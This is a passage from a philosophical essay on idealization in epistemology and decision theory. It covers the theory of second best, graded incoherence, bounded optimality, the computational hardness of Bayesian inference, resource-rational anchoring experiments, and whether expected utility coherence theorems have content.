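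A key also limits a model's scope. A Bayesian can say that her model covers uncertainty about the world but not about logic, so uncertainty about an unproved theorem is not a counterexample. This is legitimate if she says so in advance, but Garber's work on old evidence showed that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to keep separate.

### Choosing a tool without rules

In *Idealization in epistemology*, Greco (2023) argues that simplified models are probably the best that theorists of knowledge can hope for. He recommends keeping a collection of partial models without expecting to merge them into one. A modeller chooses among them by "relying essentially on good judgment", and he doesn't expect anyone to find systematic rules for the choice.

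Greco applies this to a puzzle about the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran east–west, that the nearby railway ran north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Many philosophers say that Lewis's mind held two separate fragments, each consistent. Greco instead gives Lewis a single consistent set of beliefs, but which set depends on what the modeller wants to explain. The modeller uses a set in which the street runs east–west to explain why Lewis took the street to go east, and a different set to explain why he took the railway to go north.

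An obvious objection is that this doesn't explain when a tool is apt. If a modeller may switch models whenever one fails, she needs some way to tell good judgment from convenience. Roussos (2024), in *Daniel Greco's Idealization in Epistemology*, finds Greco permissive about Lewis but strict when arguing that models of credence can do everything that models of outright belief do. Thorstad, in a review with the same title as Greco's book, thinks that evidence should settle such questions case by case. For example, people monitor their own memory differently from other people's, which is hard to explain if they use the same Bayesian reasoning for both.

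Greco offers critics a partial criterion. Every model fits reality imperfectly, so a poor fit is no objection, and a critic has to produce a better model. This works when the purpose is prediction, because two models can be compared by how well they forecast the same behaviour. Rival standards cannot be compared in that way, but if a standard is meant to help people reason, we can ask whether those who move towards it reason better.

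### The improvement test

An ideal passes the *improvement test* if a partial step towards it makes a real reasoner better. Anyone who applies the test has to specify the step, the reasoner and what counts as better. For some ideals, the step is undefined. For example, every computable predictor approximates some universal prior, so "closer to a universal prior" doesn't specify a direction.

Economists have a general reason to doubt that partial steps toward an ideal help. Under certain conditions, including competition in every industry and no unpriced pollution, a market economy reaches an outcome that nobody could improve without making someone else worse off. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of these conditions, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best it can do. Meeting more of the conditions therefore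 does not always make an economy do better, a result known as the *theory of second best*.

Suppose a single firm sells dye. Each tonne costs $20 to make and does $40 of damage to a river, and the firm can sell Q tonnes at a price of 100 − Q dollars each. The firm pays nothing for the damage, which encourages it to make too much, but as a monopolist it restricts output to keep its price high. The net benefit is the dye's value to buyers minus the costs of production and damage.

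| Policy | Tonnes sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | $800 |
| Introduce competition only | 80 | $0 |
| Tax the damage only | 20 | $600 |
| Do both | 40 | $800 |

The two faults happen to cancel exactly, so correcting either one makes things worse.

A reasoner's faults can also cancel out. Suppose 1 person in 100 has a certain disease, and a positive test result is 99 times as likely in someone who has it as in someone who does not (a *likelihood ratio* of 99). Before the test, the odds of disease are 1 to 99. A positive result multiplies them by 99, which makes them even, so the right credence is 0.50. One reasoner ignores how rare the disease is, starting from even odds, and also ignores the result, so her credence is also 0.50. If she corrects only the second fault, her odds become 99 to 1 and her credence rises to 0.99, while correcting only the first lowers it to 0.01.

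The reasoner who reaches 0.99 obeys the probability rules and conditionalizes correctly on the result, so her error comes only from her prior. Learning to update correctly made her a better Bayesian but moved her from the right answer to a badly wrong one.

But one case is not enough to judge her methods. Suppose the test is positive for 99 percent of people with the disease and 1 percent of those without it. If 10,000 people take it, 99 ill people and 99 healthy people test positive, while one ill person and 9,801 healthy people test negative. We can measure a credence's error by squaring its distance from the truth, counting illness as 1 and health as 0.

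| What the reasoner uses | Credence after a positive result | Credence after a negative result | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The result only | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| The base rate only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

Over everyone tested, curing either fault cuts the reasoner's average error by a factor of about 25, because with both faults she is right about positive results by luck and badly wrong about the far more numerous negative ones. Curing the second fault alone therefore passes the test for the whole population. It fails in a clinic that sees only people who have tested positive, where it raises her average error from 0.25 to 0.49.

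Moving towards logical omniscience also gives mixed results. One step towards it is to deduce another consequence of what one already believes. Gilbert Harman objected that someone who believed every consequence of her beliefs would clutter her mind with trivialities. Kahn, in *Essays on ideal norms and non-ideal agents*, replies that people typically believe such consequences implicitly, which takes up no room. This seems right for trivial consequences, but valid deduction from a false belief can also add another false belief. A reader who trusted Mersenne's false claim that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 is prime could validly infer the falsehood that 2<sup>66</sup> × (2<sup>67</sup> − 1) equals the sum of its smaller divisors.

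### Guaranteed routes towards coherence

According to the theory of second best, a partial step toward an ideal may help or harm, so anyone who recommends one has to show that it helps. Staffel (2019), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, does this for the rule that credences must behave like probabilities. She measures how far a person's credences are from the nearest set that obeys the rule, then asks which ways of reducing the distance are sure to bring a benefit.

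Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* discusses the example of Joshua, who has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. If distance is the sum of the squared differences between credences, the nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5. Joshua can move towards it by raising both credences together. His inaccuracy is the sum of the squared errors of the two credences. His exploitability is what he is certain to lose if he sells a $1 bet on each side at the price he thinks fair.

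| Credence in heads and in tails | Inaccuracy, however the coin lands | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 60 cents |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 40 cents |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 20 cents |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | none |

Each step makes Joshua more accurate and harder to exploit, whichever way the coin lands. Staffel reports that a route with these benefits exists for any incoherent credences, given a suitable measure of distance. This ideal therefore passes the improvement test for steps along such a route, and the reasoner benefits even before reaching the ideal.

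The result depends on how we measure inaccuracy. The usual requirement is that a person who obeys the probability rules should expect her own credences to score better than any others. Squared error meets this requirement, but plain distance from the truth does not, because someone with a credence of 0.2 in heads would expect to score best by reporting zero.

The guarantee also covers only some ways of becoming coherent. Suppose Mary has a credence of 0.9 that it will rain and 0.3 that it will not. Moving to the nearest coherent pair, 0.8 and 0.2, lowers her inaccuracy from 0.10 to 0.08 if it rains and from 1.30 to 1.28 if it doesn't. Moving to 0.1 and 0.9 also makes her perfectly coherent, but her inaccuracy if it rains rises to 1.62. Glauber De Bona and Staffel conclude in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) that valuing accuracy and valuing coherence are compatible but not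 equivalent.

Konek objects that the guaranteed route may not be the best one. Suppose Joshua knows that the coin lands heads 20 percent of the time. He should then kehis credence in heads and raise his credence in tails to 0.8. This lowers his expected inaccuracy from 0.68 to 0.32, whereas the guaranteed route lowers it only to 0.50. That route can also lead him to worse decisions. Suppose one option pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, while another loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. With a credence of 0.2 in heads, Joshua picks the second option, which is worth 4.6 on average. Once the guaranteed route raises that credence above one third, he switches to the first, which is worth only 3.8, even though he has become harder to exploit.

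Konek concludes that exploitability is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. He proposes measuring this by the decisions they lead to, and shows that if this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some route guarantees improvement in both accuracy and guidance. This repairs Staffel's argument, but it does not show that Joshua should take that route, because his evidence favors a different one. Staffel does not claim that he should, since she says her theory evaluates credences and cannot by itself settle how a particular person should change them.

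A further difficulty is that a reasoner who starts closer to coherence may not stay closer after learning new evidence. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel 2021) notes that conditionalization is not defined for incoherent starting credences. For example, someone with a credence of 0.3 in "X and E" but 0.2 in E would have a credence of 1.5 in X after learning E. The paper uses an argument about bets placed over time to find a property that updating plans should have even for such people. Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* considers a milder form of incoherence, in which a person can still multiply her credences by the probability of what she observes. In his example, two people update this way after one coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the one who began closer to coherence stays closer, but if it lands tails, the other ends up closer. Babic objects that a judgment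 of who is more rational should not depend on luck. His example relies on his choice of updating rule, but a defender of approximate coherence needs some rule, because people revise their credences constantly.

Coherence is also only one part of the Bayesian ideal. Jackson explains in *Settling the Unsettled* that Staffel then considers thinkers who must meet other norms at the same time. The reasoner who ignored both the base rate and the test result is one of these. Her credences in illness and in health add up to 1 both before and after she moves from 0.50 to 0.99. She has no incoherence to reduce, so she cannot use the guaranteed routes to tell that correcting one fault will take her further from the right answer.

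## Agents for whom thinking has a cost

Joshua's credences became more accurate with each step towards coherence, and the steps took no time, memory or effort. Real reasoners need all three for every improvement, and could have used them for something else. An ideal passes the *cost test* if it accounts for these resources. Logical omniscience and the universal prior both fail because neither accounts for the work of reaching an answer. A logical inductor does only slightly better, since it limits its traders' computing time but not its own.

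Failing the test does little harm when a problem takes little computation, as noughts and crosses does for a computer, but it matters more for harder problems. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues that even when we know a machine can compute something, how fast it can do so is more than a practical matter. He lists logical omniscience and economic rationality among the topics that speed bears on.

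Herbert Simon complained that economists' models left out the limited time and deliberative powers of real people and firms. He counted a reasoner's own limits as part of the problem it faces, writing in 1955 that the environment may lie partly "within the skin of the biological organism". As an alternative, he proposed *satisficing*, or taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who faces seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. She may take the second, which pays between $5.50 and $9.75, without looking at the remaining five.

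### The best program instead of the best action

Simon's work helped describe how people choose, but Russell and Subramanian (1995) argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that it produced no general account of how a limited agent ought to work. To supply one, they compared several meanings of "rational". A *perfectly rational* agent takes the act with the highest expected utility at every instant. A *calculatively rational* program eventually returns the act that would have been best when it started thinking. In chess, such a program finds the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and lose on time.

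An obvious remedy is to weigh the thinking too, and choose the best combination of calculation and action for each decision. But making that choice also takes time, and it is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by judging whole programs. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environment. In symbols, the two ideals are:

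- perfect rationality: f<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>f</sub> V(f, E)
- bounded optimality: l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>l ∈ L(M)</sub> V(l, M, E)

"Argmax" picks out whatever gives the highest value. V is the expected utility of the resulting history in environment E, or the average over a set of environments. In the definition of perfect rationality, f ranges over every rule for turning observations into actions, including rules that no machine could carry out in time. In the definition of bounded optimality, l ranges only over L(M), the programs that machine M can run. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory has 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> of them. At least one must have the best expected score in tournament chess, so the machine can always meet the standard.

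Limits can also change which behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Perfect reasoners who play a fixed number of rounds defect in all of them. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Abraham Neyman stated in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. The simplest case is a machine with fewer states than there are rounds. It can't count to the last round, so it can't wait until then to defect. So the conclusion that defection is the only stable outcome fails the relaxation test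 when we limit the players' memory.

### A program with a deadline

Russell and Subramanian constructed agents that provably meet their standard in simple tasks. Each agent has several decision procedures, which differ in running time and in quality, the average reward for acting on a procedure's answer. The agent runs its procedures in a fixed order until the deadline, then acts on the best answer it has. In their example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively.

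| Program | Reward if the deadline is at 8 seconds | Average reward if it is equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.2 | 0.21 |

When the designer knows the deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. When she doesn't, the slow procedure finishes only 30 percent of the time and has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the medium procedure is the better program even though its answers are worse.

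A simulated mail sorter had to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrived, using neural networks that were more accurate the longer they ran. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7 percent on the same hardware. This advantage grew as the gaps between letters became less regular.

If a designer doesn't even know how likely each deadline is, she can run the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then those for 2, 4 and 8 seconds. In the example, the sequence runs nothing, then the quick procedure twice, then the slow one. On a machine four times as fast, it produces an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, its answer is at least as good as that of any program in the table on the original machine. Russell and Subramanian call a program *asymptotically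 bounded-optimal* if some fixed increase in speed lets it match every rival on all sufficiently complex tasks. This guarantees more than optimality with unlimited time, because the same increase has to be enough against all rivals.

Deciding when to stop has become a practical problem for AI agents. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists runaway use of resources among agents' recurring failures. An operating system can cut off a program that exceeds a limit, but it can't weigh the resources the program would still use against the value of the goal. Foster wants designers to give agents resource budgets tied to their goals.

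### Slowing down a perfect reasoner

AI researchers traditionally began with a program that eventually finds the right answer, then added shortcuts to make it faster. Russell and Subramanian doubted that such programs are good starting points for finding the best program a machine can run, though they called this belief unproven. As the library example showed, a designer can't use a theory that considers only final answers to decide which shortcuts to take. The best program may also look nothing like the perfect reasoner. Russell and Subramanian agreed with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used a philosophy department's admissions procedure to argue that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

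Chess provides evidence on both sides. Shannon started from perfect play, and that approach eventually led to a program that beat a world champion, but the program relied on estimates that a perfect player doesn't need. The traditional approach works well in the deadline example, where cutting the slow procedure's running time from 7 seconds to 6.4 would raise its average reward to 0.252 and make it the best program. Small savings are enough there because the slow procedure is already nearly fast enough, but they would not be enough for a method that takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

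### Why approximation may not help

Many psychologists who model people as Bayesians concede that nobody carries out the full calculation, and propose that the mind approximates it. This makes their models feasible only if the approximation is easy enough to compute.

Modellers often write a Bayesian reasoner's beliefs as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. If each of 100 yes-or-no variables has at most three direct influences, the network needs at most 800 probabilities, while listing one for every combination of values would take about 10<sup>30</sup>. The network makes the beliefs small enough to store, but using them can still be hard.

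Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is *NP-hard*, so a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. ("Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.) The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables meets a set of conditions such as "A or B or not C". In the network, a fair coin toss decides each variable, and a final variable is true exactly when every condition holds. If 5 of the 1,024 choices for ten variables work, the final variable has a probability of 5/1,024 of being true. Someone who could always tell quickly whether this probability was above zero could solve every such puzzle quickly.

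Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard. Suppose a reasoner can estimate the probability of A, given that all the conditions hold, with an error of less than 1/2. If the puzzle has a solution, then some solution makes A true when her estimate is at least 1/2, and some solution makes A false when it is lower. She can fix A accordingly, do the same for B, and continue until she has a complete solution. Dagum and Luby (1997) note in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that the hardness result covers networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Inference may be easier in networks without such extreme probabilities.

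*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) applies these findings to a step in many models of the mind, finding the most probable explanation of some observations. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable. *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015) considers other meanings of "approximate", such as resembling the best explanation without being nearly as probable. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee to get even one variable right.

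Approximate methods nevertheless often give good answers quickly, though only on some kinds of problem, as Kwisthout and colleagues explain. If each of 100 yes-or-no variables depends only on the one before it, exact inference takes a few hundred multiplications. More generally, the difficulty depends on the network's *tree-width*, a measure of how far its connections are from forming a simple branching tree. Exact inference with 100 yes-or-no variables takes roughly 100 × 2<sup>w+1</sup> steps for a tree-width of w. That is 1,600 steps for a tree-width of 3 and more than 10<sup>17</sup> for a tree-width of 50.

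A modeller can therefore make a Bayesian model feasible by restricting it to networks of low tree-width. This restriction is a domain assumption in Musgrave's terms. To justify it, the modeller needs evidence that people's problems have this structure, which the claim that the mind approximates Bayes does not provide.

### What the hardness results assume

The theorems of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby are proved, but they rule out fast methods only under a further assumption. Which assumption is needed depends on the conclusion being drawn.

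| Conclusion about Bayesian networks | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No fast method always gives an exact or nearly exact answer | P does not equal NP | Open |
| No fast method that uses random choices is reliably right | Fast randomized programs cannot solve every problem in NP | Open |
| Fast inference requires low tree-width | The Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted |

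The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the claim that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps, for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly, and Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true. Low tree-width may therefore still be necessary for fast inference, but Kwisthout's proof no longer supports this because it relied on the hypothesis.

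The refutation doesn't make hard inference practical. The exponent in OpenAI's running time is proportional to n log log n/√(log n). If the constant were 1 and the logarithms base 2, a puzzle with a million variables would take about 2<sup>970,000</sup> steps, compared with 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> for trying every possibility.

P versus NP is still open, so the rest of the objection stands for now. Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for believing that P does not equal NP in another post on the blog, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), though he says that neither is a proof. The first is that many people have looked for a fast method for the hardest problems in NP without finding one. The second is that a fast method for any of them would solve every problem in NP. The history of the Exponential Time Hypothesis weakens the first reason, because that hypothesis also went unrefuted for 27 years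 after Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it.

Drawing random samples is a popular way to approximate Bayesian inference, but Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that it is also intractable in general. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* reports, however, that under reasonable assumptions a program can sample quickly from some distributions whose probabilities it could not efficiently calculate. A mind that draws samples might therefore handle some problems that a mind that calculates probabilities could not.

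### Anchoring as stopping early

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people, under the name *resource-rational analysis*. The modeller describes the problem a person has to solve, lists the mental operations available and their costs, and works out which method gives the highest

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used.

The modeller then compares this method's behaviour with people's, and revises the assumptions if they don't match.

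One of its targets is *anchoring*, a bias that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel. When people then estimated the number of countries, their answers were too close to the wheel's number. *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) explains this as a result of sampling. In its model, the mind starts from an initial guess and makes a series of random adjustments, which would eventually produce samples from the correct Bayesian distribution. Early samples are still biased towards the starting point, but stopping early can be best when time is valuable.

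A simplified version shows why. Suppose someone's first guess is 20 minutes away from the Bayesian answer, and each adjustment halves the remaining gap. She loses 10 points for each minute of error, and each adjustment takes time worth 15 points. Her total loss is 200 points with no adjustments, and 115, 80, 70 and 72.5 points with one, two, three and four. She should stop after three, although her answer is still 2.5 minutes too close to her first guess. If each adjustment takes time worth 30 points, she should stop after two, when the gap is 5 minutes.

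Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people respond to costs in this way. Their participants saw ten past departure times of a bus, then predicted when a passenger would leave, given when he reached the stop. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. Depending on the condition, participants lost either nothing or 30 points per second, and either nothing or 10 points per unit of error. The analysis covered 24 people, whose starting guess it estimated from their answers as a delay of about 7.5 minutes. On average, they moved this far from the starting guess towards the actual departure time:

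| | Errors free | Errors costly |
|---|---|---|
| Time free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costly | 19.6% | 42.5% |

As the model predicts, people adjusted less when time was costly and more when errors were costly. The percentages are less informative than the differences between them, because even a perfect forecaster could not foresee each bus's exact delay. In a second experiment, participants first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a particular time. Their average prediction was 12.1 minutes when that time was late and 10.0 when it was early. Time and error costs again had the predicted effects.

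The evidence for optimal stopping is weaker than the evidence that costs matter. People who hurried when time was costly and took more care when errors were would produce the same pattern without optimizing anything. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that with only two levels of each cost, they can't tell whether people adjust gradually or switch between a fast mode and a slow one.

One result also conflicts with a model in which people care only about points. When people lost points for time but not for errors, the best strategy was to click anywhere at once, but they still moved a fifth of the way to the right answer, perhaps because they wanted to be right anyway. A modeller can allow for this by adding a private penalty for error, but the experimenters neither set nor measured one.

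### Finding the program and fixing the costs

Finding the best program for a limited machine may be even harder than finding the right answer to any one problem. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve outside simple cases like theirs. John Binder showed that even in those cases, a designer may need to ask exponentially many questions if the only way to learn about the deadline is to ask how likely it is to have arrived by a given time.

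Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't have to find the best method themselves, because evolution, learning and childhood development have already done most of the search. This spares the individual decision that search, but evolution and learning have limited resources too. Lieder and Griffiths accept this and don't expect people's methods to be perfectly resource-rational. They therefore also define a weaker standard, the method that is best given the limited information about the environment that a person has gained from experience and evolution. Bounded optimality thus passes the test for the resources needed to run a program, but not for those needed to find it. For example, an engineer may know that a best chess program exists for her computer without knowing which one it is.

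Another objection is that a modeller can choose the costs after seeing the behaviour. In the simplified anchoring example, three adjustments are optimal if each costs between 12.5 and 25 points, and a single adjustment is optimal if each costs between 50 and 100. Whatever number of adjustments we observe, some cost makes it optimal, so the claim that people use their resources optimally fails the content test until someone specifies the costs. Lieder and Griffiths make this danger worse by recommending that modellers revise their assumptions about mental limits when a prediction fails. They describe resource-rational analysis as a method for building models and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

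A particular model can still fail if the modeller estimates the costs in one situation and uses them to predict behaviour in another. Someone who makes three adjustments when she loses 10 points for each minute of error should make four when she loses 20, and the model is wrong if she doesn't. Researchers have found a failure of this sort in experiments where people judge whether more dots are moving left or right. In 2006, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues calculated how much evidence a person should gather before answering to earn the most points per second. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more than this. A defender of the model could again suppose that people dislike being wrong, but she would then need to measure that dislike in a different task.

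## Expected utility maximization as an ideal of choice

Expected utility theory restricts only how people's preferences fit together, not what they may value, so it allows for people who dislike being wrong about moving dots. It isn't obvious that such a permissive theory rules anything out.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known restrictions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work of the 1940s. They apply to *lotteries*, in which each outcome has a known probability. The philosopher Elliott Thornley lists four in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

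- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- *Transitivity*: an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers some chance of X to the same chance of Y, if the two lotteries are otherwise identical.
- *Continuity*: an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

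Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

We can derive utilities for the walker with the umbrella from her preferences. Her best outcome (dry and free) gets a utility of 1 and her worst (wet) gets 0. To find the utility of being dry and encumbered, we compare it with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Its utility is the chance of the best outcome at which she likes the gamble exactly as much as being dry and encumbered for certain. Leaving the umbrella at home gives her a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so she should take it if that utility is 1/2 and leave it if it is 1/3. The end points 0 and 1 are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

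If the outcomes are sums of money, the conditions rule out some common preferences. In a version of a puzzle that Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function for money can represent both preferences.

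### "As if" and realist readings

The theorem shows that preferences meeting the four conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility. A habit, a committee or a lookup table could produce such preferences without calculating an expected utility. On the *as if* reading, an agent maximizes expected utility if its preferences fit this description, however it reaches them. The philosopher James Dreier concluded that "maximize your expected utility" is misleading advice, because someone who meets the conditions already does so, and someone who breaks them has no utility function to maximize.

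On the *realist* reading, credences and utilities are states inside the agent that cause its choices. This claim is stronger, so it predicts more. As Ngo points out in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the four conditions concern an agent's preferences at a single time, so they don't connect Monday's preferences with Tuesday's. But if the walker's choices come from a lasting utility function and a separate credence in rain, a new forecast should change her decisions about the umbrella, the washing and the picnic together.

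Choices alone may not reveal what these states are. Suppose the walker's credence in rain is 0.5 instead of 0.6, but everything matters to her 20 percent more when it rains and 20 percent less when it doesn't. Because 0.5 × 1.2 is 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.4, every act has the same expected utility as before, and she makes the same choices.

AI researchers face a similar problem when they infer people's preferences from behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common model, in which the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to e<sup>βU</sup>. U is the option's expected utility, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. With expected utilities of 5 and 4, the walker takes the umbrella 73 percent of the time if β is 1 and 99 percent of the time if β is 5. But reversing the signs of both β and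 U leaves every probability unchanged. Her behaviour therefore can't show whether she usually does what she wants, or has the opposite preferences and usually does what she least wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that favouring simpler models is not enough to exclude such possibilities.

### Savage's small worlds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives both the agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. For Savage, an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world. In one of his examples, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

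| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

Two states and six outcomes make 36 acts, and Savage's conditions require the cook to have preferences among all of them. One of them, which no cook could bring about, yields a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten and no omelette if it is good.

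Savage called a simplified situation like this a *small world*. The alternative would be to choose a single policy for one's whole life in view of everything that might happen, which he called "utterly ridiculous". He thought it beyond human power even to plan a picnic or play chess in this way. In Musgrave's terms, the restriction to small worlds is a domain assumption. But Savage admitted that he could not state criteria for small worlds, and thought that selecting them might be a matter of judgment and experience.

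A badly chosen small world can lead to a wrong result. For example, a rotten sixth egg may mean that the whole box was old, which would make a five-egg omelette less appealing. Savage assumed that an outcome is worth the same in every state, and he used the same assumption to exclude alternatives like the walker's credence of 0.5. The cook can meet this assumption by treating an omelette from fresh eggs and one from doubtful eggs as different outcomes. This makes her small world a little larger, and the theory gives no rule for when to stop dividing outcomes.

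### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

If she never stops, the theory loses its content. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximizes some utility function if utility can depend on the whole history of the world. One such function assigns 1 to the history that an agent actually produces and 0 to every other, so even a robot that only twitches gets the highest possible score. Where chance affects what happens, the function can instead reward the agent at each step for doing whatever it would actually do in that situation.

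Ngo describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that highly optimized agents will appear coherent, had used such a trip to illustrate incoherence. Her preferences are circular and have cost her $150 if the outcomes are cities, but they can be coherent if the outcomes are whole histories, since she may like round trips. The Allais paradox disappears in the same way if getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million counts as a worse outcome than getting nothing without having had that option.

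Some decision rules, such as choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities, don't fit the ordinary expected utility formula. But Chu and Halpern showed that a generalized expected utility, in which other operations can replace addition and multiplication, can represent essentially all decision rules. Without limits on the outcomes or on the formula, expected utility maximization fails the content test, as the universal prior did.

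### Limits on what utility may depend on

One way to restore content is to require that utility depend only on the state of the world at a single moment. Ngo objects that no theorem requires this and that it excludes ordinary goals. Someone may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, but the world in the final year may hold no record of whether anyone read it in earlier years. A musician may want to play a whole song, not just play its last note while falsely believing she played the rest. Many people also care about keeping promises, which depends on the past.

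Even with this restriction, the ban on circular preferences may rule nothing out. The traveller returns to San Francisco older and with new memories, so her situation is never exactly the same as when she left. We can call her preferences circular only if we decide that such differences don't count. Ngo later lost confidence in the precise definitions he had used, but not in the broad argument.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes are the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and different otherwise. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Her preferences look circular, but she may think staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome. Since she can reasonably care about cowardice, staying at home counts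 as two different outcomes. But Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to care, for its own sake, whether one could have kept something for free.

This principle restores content by adding a view about what people may reasonably care about, which the representation theorem doesn't provide. It may also help little in predicting a machine, which might care about something no reasonable person would.

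In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that a utility function is informative when it describes behaviour more briefly than a list would. Listing a thousand unpredictable twitches, each to the left or the right, takes about 1,000 bits, and a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches is no shorter. But "minimize distance", together with a map, can describe a driver's routes between a million pairs of addresses. A description's length depends on the language, but this matters little when the saving is so large.

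Designers can also impose limits. If they train a delivery robot by scoring how many parcels arrive each hour, driving in circles will lower its score, so we can expect the robot to stop circling. This prediction has content, but it comes from knowing how they trained the robot, not from a theorem about preferences.

### The money pump for completeness

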